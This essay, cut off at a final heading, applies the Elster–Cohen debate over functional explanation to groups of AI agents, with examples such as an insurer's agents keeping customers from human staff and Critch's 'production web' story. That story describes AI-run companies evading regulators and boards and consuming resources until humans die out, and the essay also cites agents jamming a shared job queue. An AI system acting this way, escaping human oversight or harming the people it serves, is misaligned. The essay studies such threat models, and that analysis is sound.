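# Functional explanation and the missing-mechanism objection: when can a group of AI systems be said to have misaligned aims?

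## What it can mean to say that a group of AI systems serves an end

A functional explanation explains why something exists or persists by citing an effect that it has. Biologists explain hearts this way when they say that hearts are there to pump blood, and social scientists have long explained institutions the same way. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* points out that the social cases are awkward because the purposes social scientists invoke generally belong to a society or a class, not to any particular individual. Marx's view that the state served the interests of the ruling class is a standard example. People now talk about groups of AI systems in much the same way, saying that a group of agents "serves" or "pursues" some end, although nobody gave the agents that end and no agent holds it. Such a claim can mean at least five different things, some easy to establish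 and some very hard, and much of the confusion comes from shifting from one meaning to another.

Suppose an insurer runs its customer service on AI agents from three vendors. A chat agent answers first contacts, a telephone agent takes the cases that chat cannot settle, and a scheduling agent books callbacks with the insurer's human staff. The telephone agent has instructions to check a customer's documents before any callback, so it sends people with missing papers back to chat. The scheduling agent cancels a callback whenever the customer has a chat open, because an open chat suggests that the case is already being handled. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they send most customers back and forth between the agents, and few ever speak to a person. Nobody at the insurer or the vendors asked for this. An observer who reads the logs says, "These agents serve to keep customers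 away from humans."

Customers do not want it. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 of them, and 87% called the option of reaching a human essential, although half also said generative AI made dealing with companies easier. From January 1, 2027, Californians will have a legal right to a human agent, either within 15 minutes or by appointment within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

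### Collectives, goal-holders and misalignment

The insurer's agents form an AI collective, meaning several AI systems whose actions affect one another, whether or not they share a model, an owner or a task. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a similar term, "multi-agent system", as a network of interacting agents that may adapt to one another's behavior and goals. The AI company Anthropic, in a study of simulated consultancies and software teams, uses the narrower notion of an AI organization, whose members take different roles, communicate, and work toward a common goal. This narrower notion can't help determine whether the insurer's agents have a common goal, because it includes one in its definition.

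A goal-holder is a member, designer or operator who both represents the end and acts for it. A manager at the insurer who notices the low staffing bill and is pleased by it becomes a goal-holder only when she does something to keep it low.

Misalignment is harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with the intentions, values or norms of humans, who may be developers, users, a community or society as a whole. A common definition of alignment covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behavior. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, frontier systems have, so in practice research deals with behavior.

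Even then, two standards are in use. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates deviation from a specified target from the broader charge that a system's behavior had harmful results, and argues that the target must be set beforehand. Otherwise critics can describe almost any bad outcome as unintended after the fact. If the insurer's contracts with its vendors promised a human on request, the collective has missed a target that anyone can check. If nobody set a standard until the complaints came in, the charge of misalignment is much weaker.

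The term "collective misalignment" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a group's behavior departs from what people want or from what its members favor individually. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, use a version of the second meaning. They repeatedly told copies of one language model how the rest of a group of fifty stood on a two-sided question, and asked each copy to pick a side. On one question, the group settled on the same side whenever it began evenly split, but on the opposite side in virtually every run when nine in ten began there. The researchers call that opposite outcome misaligned because it differs from what the group does when it starts evenly split, regardless of what people want.

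The insurer's collective may be misaligned in both senses if each of its agents, acting alone, would find a human for a customer who asked for one. Misaligned behavior in either sense does not imply that the collective has an aim, so a misaligned aim would have to be established separately.

### Five readings of one sentence

**An effect.** On the weakest reading, the observer's remark means that fewer customers reach a human because of how these agents interact. This is false if customers would reach a human just as rarely with the agents kept apart, for example because the insurer employs only four people to answer the telephone. Even this reading therefore requires a comparison with that case, and a low number in the logs is not enough to establish it.

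Effects that nobody asked for already occur in experiments. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. Agents with no other means of coordinating flooded the system with programs that asked for a slot thirty times a second. One run had 2.4 million job requests and 117 accepted jobs. The agents wrote these programs to get their own jobs through, and the queue jammed as a result, so it would be odd to say that the programs were there to jam it.

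In *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, the sociologists Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025) complain that researchers often use "function" as a synonym for "effect", which adds nothing to an explanation. They separate two uses that do add something. One is the **role function**, which is what a part contributes to the working of a larger system, whatever the reason the part is there. It helps to answer the question "how does it work?" Someone who tightens a screw with a knife gives the knife a new role function, though knives do not exist to tighten screws. Similarly, fingerprints help the police keep track of people, provided that the police can collect, store and retrieve them, though fingerprints did not evolve for that purpose.

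In the insurer's case, the role reading starts from a capacity of the whole operation, such as handling forty thousand inquiries a month with a dozen human staff. The telephone agent's rule about documents contributes to that capacity by keeping customers away from the staff.

Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa describe two ways such an account can fail. The analyst may have misdescribed what needs explaining. Perhaps the forty thousand inquiries are piling up instead of being handled. Or the analyst may have broken the operation into parts incorrectly, which would become clear if the insurer suspended the document rule and the staff were no busier.

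Role functions are too easy to assign. The standard account comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* collects the objections to it. On this account, a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve would seem to have a function, and so would the thumping of the heart, which doctors find useful. Cummins largely accepted this. The heart works as a pump relative to circulation and as a noise-maker relative to the making of sounds, and the choice between them depends only on the researcher's interest. Similarly, the insurer's document rule has the role of keeping customers from staff for an observer who cares about staffing, and the role of producing complete files for an auditor.

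Cummins also gave up the idea of malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) explains that, on his account, a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood lacks that function. Similarly, on the role reading, if the insurer's agents began to put every caller through, they would have stopped playing their role, but nothing would have gone wrong.

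**A proper function.** A stronger claim is that the arrangement is there *because* it keeps customers away. In Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa's template, X has the function F if and only if X is there because it does F. This explains why X is there, but at first it seems illegitimate, since an effect comes after its cause and so cannot produce it.

Hearts show how a thing can exist because of what it does. Ancestral animals differed in how well their hearts pumped blood. Those whose hearts pumped better tended to leave more offspring, which inherited their kind of heart. Pumping by earlier hearts therefore helped cause later hearts, so no effect has to come before its cause. This history also distinguishes functions from lucky uses, such as holding up glasses, which is no part of why people have noses.

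A proper function of a thing is an effect that explains, through past selection or reinforcement, why the thing is there. Selection means that variants survive or get copied at different rates because of their effects. Suppose the insurer had tried a dozen routing arrangements over two years and each quarter had kept the ones with the lowest staffing bill, without asking why the bill was low. Arrangements that sent customers in circles would have survived because they kept customers from reaching staff. "These agents serve to keep customers away" would then be true in the proper-function sense, even though no one had noticed the circle.

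It would be false if the rules came with the vendors' default settings and stayed because nobody looked at them again, or if there were never any variants to choose between. It would also be false if the insurer chose the rules for a different effect, such as fewer complaints about lost documents, and the circle was a by-product. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa describe useless and even harmful customs that spread among people in this way, alongside whatever made their first practitioners successful.

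Role functions and proper functions are easy to confuse, and scholars confuse them when interpreting classic works. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* attributes to Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, the claim that the division of labor exists in order to promote social solidarity. According to Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, Durkheim carefully avoided this claim. They read him as holding only that the division of labor produces solidarity, and as insisting that its causes be investigated separately. Robert Merton distinguished manifest functions, which participants intend and recognize, from latent functions, which they do not. His distinction does not separate role functions from proper functions, because it sorts consequences by what people know about them and leaves open why the thing exists.

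Every proper function began as a role function that selection then preserved, so evidence against the role function is also evidence against the proper function. If the insurer's arrangement does not keep customers from reaching staff, it cannot have survived by doing so, and the proper-function claim is false. But evidence that it does keep them away is only circumstantial evidence about why the arrangement exists.

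**Goal-directed behavior.** The observer might instead mean that the group behaves as if it were steering toward the outcome. Following earlier philosophers, Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa give two marks of such behavior. Persistence is returning to a course or outcome after a disturbance, and plasticity is reaching the same outcome by other means or from other starting points. Neither requires any part of the system to think about the goal. A thermostat and a homing torpedo both qualify. They say a feedback device of this kind needs a built-in target, a monitor that compares the present state with the target, and an effector that acts on the difference.

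We can test this reading by disturbing the insurer's arrangement. Suppose the insurer prints a direct phone line to its staff on every letter, and more customers reach a human. If the increase lasts, the group was not goal-directed toward keeping customers away. But suppose the increase disappears within weeks because the chat agent has begun offering to call the line on customers' behalf. If the insurer forbids this and the number of customers reaching a human falls again in some third way, the claim that the group is goal-directed begins to look credible.

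A long record of few human contacts would show very little, since nothing may have disturbed the pattern. Correlations in the logs can also mislead. A good thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady by running the furnace hard on some days and hardly at all on others. Someone with only the records might conclude that the furnace has no effect on the temperature.

A further question is whether the group or one of its members is goal-directed. A telephone agent that keeps finding new ways to obtain a missing document is goal-directed toward complete files, and an outside observer could mistake its persistence for the group's. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa discuss the same problem in Marx, where each capitalist's behavior is goal-directed because competition ruins any capitalist who strays from the pursuit of profit. They deny that capitalism itself has goals and treat it as the environment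 in which capitalists act. They do think it reasonable to ascribe goals to some groups, such as a military unit, but hard to ascribe them to a crowd, and they leave the cases in between to empirical work. Formal definitions of agency try to make that work more exact.

**A goal-holder.** Finally, the remark may mean that someone wants customers kept away and is seeing to it. This is often true of actual call centers. CX Today's *Why AI Trained to Say "No" Is Failing Your Customers* reports that vendors and their clients routinely boast of 70 to 80 percent "containment", the share of inquiries that never reach a human. An executive at the contact-center software firm Five9 explained the sales pitch to the publication by calculating that a hundred thousand inquiries a week at five euros each comes to 26 million euros a year. A firm that sets a containment target and tunes its agents to meet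 it is a goal-holder, and its agents serve that goal.

The insurer in the example has no such target, by stipulation. In a real case, one would have to check the contracts, the agents' instructions, the metrics that determine managers' bonuses, and any record of the agents' reasoning. The reading is false if the end appears in none of these and nobody has it as an unrecorded aim.

A search for a person or AI system that holds the goal is likely to find goals that are close to it but different. A wish for lower costs is not a wish that customers never reach a person, and a containment target for the chat agent alone does not cover what all three agents do together. The search is also less reliable for the AI members than for people, because no one knows much about what goals such systems have. Even when someone does hold the goal, the effect may not follow, since a manager may want customers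 kept away, act on it, and fail.

### A collective that does have a goal-holder

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down and produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, the company set roughly 10,000 AI agents to work on it for about 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous and working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. We can say what this group was for without a theory of functions, because OpenAI set it to work on the problem.

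In the work described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it was the researchers who aimed to settle the problem either way, and they acted on that aim throughout. They gave some groups of agents versions of the problem whose solution would prove that the motion stays smooth, and gave other groups versions whose solution would disprove it. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem without viscosity, after some 50 hours, the researchers moved agents over from other problems and told them of the result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used a coding tool to gather the most useful insights and pass them between groups. The collective's apparent plasticity in trying new routes to the problem was in good part the result of people redirecting it.

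The case also shows that a system can satisfy one of the five readings without satisfying another, so each reading needs its own evidence. The Navier–Stokes collective had goal-holders from its first hour and needed no history of selection to have them. A thermostat has persistence but doesn't represent anything in the way a person does. The insurer's arrangement could owe its survival to selection and still collapse the first time someone prints a telephone number on a letter.

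The observer at the insurer has a set of logs and, with a proper comparison, might use them to show an effect. The philosopher Jon Elster's objection to functional explanation is aimed at people who show only an effect but talk as though they had shown more. What further evidence would justify the observer in saying that the agents are there because they keep customers away, that the group steers toward that outcome, or that somebody intends it?

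## Elster's demand for a feedback mechanism, and Cohen's reply

Elster had a precise view of what it takes to say that something is there *because* of an effect. He gave it as a definition in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and again in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983). Take an institution or a pattern of behavior, X, one of its effects, Y, and a group, Z. The function Y for group Z explains X if and only if:

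1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y is beneficial for Z.
3. The actors who produce X do not intend Y.
4. The actors in Z do not recognize Y, or at least do not recognize that X causes it.
5. Y maintains X by a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

Conditions 1 and 2 require X to be useful to somebody. Conditions 3 and 4 exclude cases where people produce X in order to get Y, or keep X going because they have noticed that it brings Y, since their intentions then explain X. Condition 5 explains why X persists. The definition is narrower than that of a proper function, which need not benefit anyone and remains a proper function after people discover it.

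The missing-mechanism objection is the charge that a functional explanation is baseless because nobody has specified the feedback mechanism, the causal path by which an effect helps to keep or spread whatever produces it. Elster thought most functional explanations in social science were open to this charge. His main opponent was the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had defended functional explanation in a 1978 book on Marx's theory of history. Their best-known exchange appeared in *Theory and Society* in 1982 (volume 11, issue 4), and *Analytical Marxism* (Roemer, 1986) collected further essays by both.

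### A case that passes and a case that fails

Suppose forty freight companies operate in one region. Some, out of habit, never send out a truck until it is nearly full, and the others run to a timetable, often with half-empty trucks. Nobody chose either habit to save money. Full trucks cost less per parcel, so the companies that wait for a full load make more profit, open new depots and train new drivers in the same habit. The timetable companies gradually go bankrupt, and after twenty years most trucks in the region leave nearly full.

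All five conditions hold here. X is the habit of waiting for a full load, Y is the lower cost per parcel, and Z is the group of companies with the habit. The habit lowers costs, and this benefits the companies. No owner adopted the habit for that reason, and we can suppose the owners credit their profits to good drivers. Lower costs lead to profits, profits to new depots, and new depots to more drivers who wait for a full load.

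Elster accepted explanations of this form. In a passage in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* (2004), a set of seminar notes with comments by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, he has no objection to explaining market behavior by a natural-selection model of competition between firms. He was less sure that real firms fit this model so neatly, and in his essay in Roemer's collection he cites a rebuttal by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. The freight explanation would fail, for example, if companies changed their habits every few months, or if fuel prices changed so fast that a habit that was profitable one year lost money the next.

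Elster took his example of a failed functional explanation from the sociologist Lewis Coser, who wrote in 1957 that conflict within and between bureaucracies provides the means for avoiding ossification. Elster focused on the word "means", which suggests that the conflict exists for a purpose. Suppose that quarrels between officials keep a ministry flexible, that the ministry benefits, that the officials are only trying to win their quarrels, and that nobody notices the benefit. Elster's first four conditions are then met, but Coser didn't explain how the ministry's flexibility keeps the officials quarreling. One possible explanation is that rigid ministries get abolished and quarrelsome ones survive, but we would need evidence that governments abolish ministries often enough, and that they do so because the ministries are rigid. The officials may simply be fighting over budgets, in which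 case they would keep fighting even if it made the ministry more rigid.

Elster was willing to assume that the alleged effect was real. His worry was about the path from the effect back to its cause, which is easy to confuse with the path from the cause to the effect. A student in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* brought up a study which found that children who ate breakfast did better in school, a result that turned out to depend on social class. Wright replied that even if breakfast had really helped, the claim would have been a functional explanation only if doing well in school somehow led children to go on eating breakfast.

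### The objection, premise by premise

Elster's reasoning, put together from the essay in Roemer's collection and his earlier books, runs roughly as follows:

1. Since effects follow their causes, Y can explain X only if X is a lasting pattern, in which earlier instances of Y help to bring about later instances of X.
2. A pattern can have benefits that play no part in sustaining it. The benefit may be an accident, or some third factor may produce both the pattern and the benefit.
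3. So a benefit explains a pattern only if there is a feedback mechanism.
4. Biologists can assume that such a mechanism exists before they know its details, because natural selection supplies one for living things in general.
5. No comparable process operates on societies in general.
6. So anyone who explains a social pattern by its function must specify the mechanism in that particular case.

Cohen agreed that benefits alone don't establish a functional explanation. He imagined ten communities without a religion, each close to collapse for lack of one. A prophet visits all ten, and only one accepts his teaching. That community survives and the other nine perish. But its members converted because they liked the prophet's looks, not because they needed a religion.

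The contrast with biology is more open to dispute. Elster's reason for premise 5 was that institutions rarely get near an equilibrium, because their environment changes too quickly relative to how fast they adapt. Species also adapt to a changing environment, so the contrast depends on relative speeds. Elster's claim could hold for parliaments but not for freight companies, and it would need to be checked separately for AI collectives, whose operators can copy a configuration in minutes.

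Cohen attacked the step to premise 6. Even if every true functional explanation has a mechanism behind it, it does not follow that we must know the mechanism to have good reason to believe the explanation.

### Why selection takes no detours

*Ulysses and the Sirens* also argues that selection is limited in what it could explain, even where it does operate. People can turn down a good offer because they expect a better one. They can also accept a loss now for a larger gain later, which Elster called an indirect strategy. Selection keeps or eliminates variants according to how they are doing at the time, so it cannot favor a variant for what it would lead to later.

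Suppose a depot can be organized in three ways, with yearly profits of 5, 3 and 9, and a company can get from the first to the third only through the second. A company that happens to move from 5 to 3 falls behind its competitors and probably closes, so the industry stays at 5. An owner who foresees the 9 can borrow money to get through the years at 3 and earn more in the end. If we found that an industry had moved from the first way to the third, we would have some reason to look for a person who planned it, although a lucky company might also have got there without a plan if competition was weak or the period of low profits was short.

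In his essay in Roemer's collection, Elster makes the same point with the example of a moving target. An archer aims at where the target will be when the arrow arrives, but adaptation without intention always moves toward where the target is now, so it will be late if the target moves quickly.

Selection is therefore a poor mechanism for explaining a costly practice by benefits that arrive only much later. Someone must have foreseen those benefits, and Elster's third condition then fails because the actors intended them. An AI system that can plan may be able to accept a loss for a later gain even if the process that trained it could not, so what selection produces does not automatically share this limit.

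### The capitalist state and the sliding time scale

Marxists have often claimed that the state in a capitalist society exists to protect capitalism. This claim easily explains laws that directly favor business, but it has more trouble with welfare benefits and legal immunities for trade unions, which cost employers money. A determined theorist can reply that these measures prevent unrest and so protect capitalism in the long run. If the unions then use their immunities to win higher wages, the theorist can argue that better-paid workers will eventually buy more goods.

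Elster complained that a theorist can stop tracing consequences wherever it suits the theory. The theorist can also change the beneficiary. As a student in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* summarizes Elster's 1982 article, a policy may serve the individual capitalist who wants profit, the capitalist class, which may have to curb individual greed, or "Capital", which may have to keep its distance from the class to seem legitimate. With three possible beneficiaries and any stopping date to choose from, it is hard to think of a policy that would count against the theory. Elster thought Marxists had given themselves a great deal of freedom in what they called functional, though not so much that anything could pass as functional for anything.

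Cohen largely agreed with him on this. In one of his essays in Roemer's collection, he writes that people who make the claim about the state rarely say what evidence would weaken it, so every action of the state confirms it. Once they are satisfied that a policy is functional for capitalism, they treat that function as explaining the policy, often without noticing that this is a stronger claim.

Fixing the date and the beneficiary beforehand would deal with the looseness, much as Großmann asks critics of AI to fix the target before judging the outcome. But the long-run version would still have a problem with indirect strategies, which accept a loss now for a later gain, as when a state gives up profits to make capitalism safe in thirty years. If ministers planned this, their plan explains the policy, but otherwise we need to know what kept the policy going during the years when it only harmed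 the interests it supposedly served.

### Cohen's reply

Cohen first corrected a common misunderstanding of what functional explanations claim. When small workshops in an industry give way to large factories, which produce more cheaply, Cohen says the factories grew because the industry was of a sort in which growth *would* lower costs. This was true before any factory grew, so the explanation does not treat the later fall in costs as the cause of the growth.

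This formulation also suggests how to test such a claim. Suppose that historians compare forty industries. In twenty of them, larger plants would have been cheaper to run, and plants grew in eighteen. In the other twenty, larger plants would have saved nothing, and plants grew in only two. The historians could reasonably conclude that plants grow because growth saves money, even if nobody knew whether managers had worked this out or competition had ruined the firms that stayed small. In his 1982 reply, Cohen called the evidence he wanted "appropriately consonant and discrepant parallel instances".

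Cohen's comparison tests whether plants tend to be large in the cases where size would lower costs. This is the right kind of evidence for a functional explanation, and historians can collect it without knowing the mechanism. If they found only that large plants have low costs, they would learn how size affects costs but not why the plants are large.

We often know that one thing explains another before we know how. A child who has never heard of oxygen can be certain that a match lit because someone struck it. Cohen's best example is an observer who knows no genetics or evolutionary theory, but sees species after species of insect develop resistance to the pesticides that farmers introduce. The observer will conclude that the insects develop resistance because it protects them. This conclusion is correct, even though the observer cannot say how the resistance comes about. Cohen granted that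 social scientists may never find cases this clear, but pointed out that their other explanations also rest on weaker evidence than natural scientists can demand.

Cohen called the missing account of how the explanation works an *elaboration*, and he described four kinds. In a purposive elaboration, managers see that larger plants would be cheaper and build them. In a Darwinian one, plants grow for various reasons, such as the prestige of size, and competition eliminates the firms whose plants stayed small. In a Lamarckian one, named after the biologist who thought that organs adapt through use, something changes in a useful direction in response to the demands of its environment, without any prior stock of chance variants. In the fourth kind, which involves self-deception, the benefit works through people's minds, but they do not fully admit it to themselves.

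Some of the disagreement is therefore about words. A purposive elaboration violates Elster's third condition, so he would call the resulting explanation intentional. In *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation*, Wright distinguishes intentional explanations, which cite the effects people anticipate, from functional explanations, which cite the effects a practice actually has. If managers turned out to have planned the large plants, that would confirm Cohen's explanation in his sense of "functional" and refute it in Elster's.

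The Darwinian kind is more interesting because it leaves individual cases unexplained. Cohen noted that we could not say any particular firm grew because of the savings, which explain only why the industry as a whole came to consist of large firms. His ten communities are similar, although he used them for a different purpose. The surviving community did not become religious because it needed a religion, but the collapse of communities without one explains why every surviving community has one. A functional explanation can be true of a population even if it doesn't explain why any individual member is the way it is.

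### The rejoinder about correlation

By 1986 Elster had conceded, in Roemer's collection, that Cohen's proposal is hard to fault in principle. He had come to read Cohen as proposing that a *consequence law* can support a functional explanation. Such a law has the form "if (if A, then B), then A", which means that whenever A would bring about B, A occurs. With good evidence for such a law, we could explain a particular A by its tendency to produce B without knowing the mechanism.

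He still thought that such laws could mislead, and took an example from the historian Paul Veyne. In classical antiquity, the poor accepted the rule of the powerful, which was useful to the rulers. On Veyne's account, the poor did so because people tend to make peace with what they cannot change, and the rulers did nothing to bring this about. This resignation appeared only where inequality was severe, and rulers had a use for it only there, since moderate inequality produced neither resignation nor revolt. So the law "whenever resignation would be useful to the rulers, resignation occurs" holds, and it passes Cohen's test with both consonant and discrepant cases. But severe inequality explains both the resignation and its usefulness, and the usefulness does not explain why the resignation occurs.

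This difficulty is serious because it arises from the structure of functional claims, which are second-order causal claims. The fact that X would cause Y is supposed to be a cause of X. But the conditions that make X useful in some places and useless in others may also produce X in a way that doesn't depend on its usefulness. In *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science*, the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that this structure gives functional explanations a special testing problem, which some of their defenders had denied, and that knowledge of mechanisms can solve it.

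Elster also worried about what he called preemption. Suppose the rulers would have manipulated the poor into submission if the poor had not submitted by themselves. The rulers' readiness to act then guarantees that the consequence law holds, so the law is no coincidence. Yet in any given case the poor submitted because of their own psychology, and the rulers never had to act. The rulers are a standby mechanism, which would restore a pattern if something disturbed it. The philosopher Philip Pettit later argued that functional explanations can legitimately rest on such mechanisms.

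Elster's remaining objections were practical. Many large claims in social theory concern things that happened once or a few times, such as the rise of capitalism, and one case cannot support a law. If the law requires that a practice was the best one available at the time, that can also be very hard to establish. He also thought a researcher would usually learn more by looking for the mechanism than by collecting more cases.

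Elster gave up his earlier claim that only a complete feedback mechanism could improve a functional explanation. He imagined a society in which upward mobility increases prosperity because talented people move into the ruling class. Prosperity makes the regime seem legitimate, so people want to rise within it rather than overthrow it. Prosperity also creates openings, and desire and opportunity together produce more mobility. Someone who knew only that mobility occurs wherever it would increase prosperity would have a weak explanation. If they then discovered that prosperity brings both legitimacy and openings, they would have a better one, although they still wouldn't know how legitimacy leads back to mobility. Once they know that last link, the functional explanation has become an ordinary causal one, so Elster still called functional explanation second-best.

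In 1968, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe had already described functional explanations as ordinary causal loops. His model contains a variable that tends to stay steady, a structure that keeps it steady, and a reverse causal link through which changes in the variable make the structure more or less active. He thought that many social, psychological and biological processes could supply the reverse link, and that such explanations were no more confusing and no less testable than other causal claims. He also suggested that if people give erratic and unconvincing reasons for a practice, and the practice continues where those reasons do not apply, one of its unrecognized effects is probably sustaining it.

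Thinking of the explanation as a loop shows what could settle a dispute like the one over resignation. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski reported that Trobriand Islanders used magic when they fished in the dangerous open sea but not in the safe lagoon. This fits the idea that magic persists because it calms anxiety, but it also fits the idea that danger produces magic in some other way. If the fishermen found another way to calm their nerves while the sea remained as dangerous as before, we could see whether they gave up the magic. If they did, their anxiety had been sustaining it, and if they didn't, something other than the loop kept it going. This experiment would change the effect while holding danger, the suspected third factor, fixed, which would be hard to do with a survey of islands.

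Elster had to give up the claim that a functional explanation without a mechanism is always baseless, and he fell back on the view that providing the mechanism is the only workable research strategy. Cohen kept his point that we can have evidence for a functional explanation before we know the mechanism, but he admitted that nobody had given good elaborations of Marx's main functional claims and that his own were not very satisfactory. His reply helps only those who have many parallel cases and some way of ruling out third factors.

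Human societies rarely offer either, but AI collectives could offer both, because people can run the same collective many times under different conditions. In the insurer's case, researchers could check whether the circular routing is common in firms where it would keep customers from staff and rare in firms where it would not, such as those whose staff have a public telephone line. A third factor, such as firm size, could still produce this pattern. Large firms may be more likely both to buy agents from several vendors, which produces the circles, and to have too few staff, which makes the circles save money. A stronger test would be to give some firms free extra staff, so that the circles saved them nothing, and see whether those firms then dropped the routing. However, a hundred collectives built from one model may all behave alike because of what that model learned, and would then be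 much weaker evidence than a hundred independent cases.

### Mechanisms without individualism

Elster combined his demand for mechanisms with methodological individualism, and readers often treat the two as one doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* traces individualism to the sociologist Max Weber and describes it as requiring us to explain social phenomena by showing how they result from the actions of individuals, and to explain those actions by the beliefs and other mental states that motivate them. Elster's 1985 version is that all social phenomena can in principle be explained in ways that involve only individuals, with their properties, goals, beliefs and actions. Ylikoski (2017), in *Methodological Individualism*, takes this version to capture the spirit of the view and adds that many individualists regard it as almost trivial.

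The demand for a feedback mechanism is a demand for a path from the effect back to the pattern, and individualism adds the requirement that we describe that path in terms of individuals. In the freight example, we could describe the path entirely in terms of companies' costs, their profits, and the rates at which they expand and close. These facts depend on what managers and customers do, but we can see that the loop exists without knowing anyone's reasons. Steel reaches the same conclusion in *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science*. He accepts that mechanisms help test functional claims but denies that this supports individualism, because the mechanisms need not consist of interactions between individuals.

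An explanation can also satisfy both demands at once. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whose example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, described how a path forms in a wood. One person pushes through where the undergrowth is thinnest and flattens it a little. The next person takes the same route because it is now slightly easier, and eventually there is a path that nobody planned. Hayek was an individualist, and his explanation refers only to walkers and their choices. It also meets Elster's conditions, if we assume that the walkers never notice they are making the path. Their walking makes the route easier, which benefits them although they didn't aim at it, and the easier route brings more walkers.

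Even individualists have accepted explanations that stop short of individuals. J. W. N. Watkins, a student of Karl Popper, distinguished "rock-bottom" explanations, which reach individual actions, from "half-way" ones, such as an account that relates inflation to the unemployment rate. He thought a half-way explanation was unfinished but could still be true and useful. Cohen held a similar view of functional explanations that lack an elaboration.

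Which of the two demands we accept matters a great deal for AI collectives. If every social explanation must end in the beliefs and intentions of individuals, then we would have to settle whether AI agents have beliefs and intentions, and which ones, before we could explain the behavior of a group of them. The demand for a feedback mechanism doesn't require this, because we can find out whether an effect of a group's behavior leads people to keep or copy the group without knowing what goes on inside its members.

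Elster's individualism also led him to suspect that functional explanation commits its users to strange collective minds. He complained that Marx treats "Capital" and "Humanity" as subjects that somehow come before the people who make them up. Schwartz (1993), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, replies that this objection works only on an implausible reading of methodological individualism, which would do away with social phenomena altogether. Someone can say that a law persists because it benefits landowners, meaning that landowners vote for the politicians who keep it, without supposing that the landowners form a single mind.

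Schwartz also uses Elster's view of explanation to argue against Elster's conclusion. Cohen thought that a functional explanation rests on a law, while Elster thought that explaining something means giving the mechanism that produces it. Schwartz argues that laws cannot adequately account for functional explanation and that Elster's approach accounts for it better. The case of resignation in antiquity supports Schwartz, because the law in that case was true but the explanation was false. Where a mechanism exists, as among the freight companies, Elster has no reason left to call the functional explanation illegitimate. The observer at the insurer could meet Elster's standard with records showing that the insurer kept the circular routing because of the savings it produced.

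## The objection in the debate over AI economies that nobody steers

In 2021 two AI researchers, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, had much the same debate as Elster and Cohen, without citing them. Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several stories in which AI leads to human extinction and no single person, company or machine is the cause. In the comments, Christiano doubted that the stories explained why extinction would follow, and the two argued about it at length.

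### The production web

In the main story, software companies start selling "management assistants", which study a company's cash flow and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind, so nearly all companies automate. The most automated ones, in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, trade with each other and with robotic manufacturers until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of these companies develops an engineering assistant, which can improve the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all of the web's human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

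At first people do very well. Goods are extremely cheap, which makes it hard to bring an antitrust case, because the legal test is harm to consumers. The companies switch from banks to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something has gone wrong, the companies are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The web of companies keeps using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

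Critch says that we could loosely describe each company's objective as "maximizing production" in its sector, but that its true objective is a large and opaque network of parameters, which training shaped to yield productive business practices. He does not say that the web of companies as a whole has an objective. But we still need to explain why the whole web keeps producing when this no longer does people any good.

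Critch explains the production web's growth as a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who is in front. He then retells the production web story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate to avoid losing the companies' business. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives them all. Critch calls this pressure a "control loop" that keeps the world moving toward faster production and eliminates slower producers, including humans. If he is right, aligning or shutting down one company would achieve little, and it would be better to reduce the pressure on all of them.

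The restaurant is an awkward comparison because the walkers all want to get there, and that shared aim explains where they end up. Nobody in the production web wants the ending. The retellings clarify what Critch means by "robust", but they are not evidence that real economies are robust in this way, because he wrote them all to end the same way. "Control loop" also suggests a thermostat, but competition has no setting for how much the world should produce. It is more like the freight example, in which companies expanded because full trucks cost less. To explain the web in that way, we would need to know which companies expand, which of their traits makes them expand, and how that trait spreads.

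Critch warns against treating these processes as agents, but he suggests an informal test for readers who want to do so anyway. The process must cut across the boundaries of the agents it runs on, and it must tend to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of them. This test is too easy to pass. A traffic jam passes it, because it involves many cars and persists when any one of them leaves the road.

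### Where is the goal?

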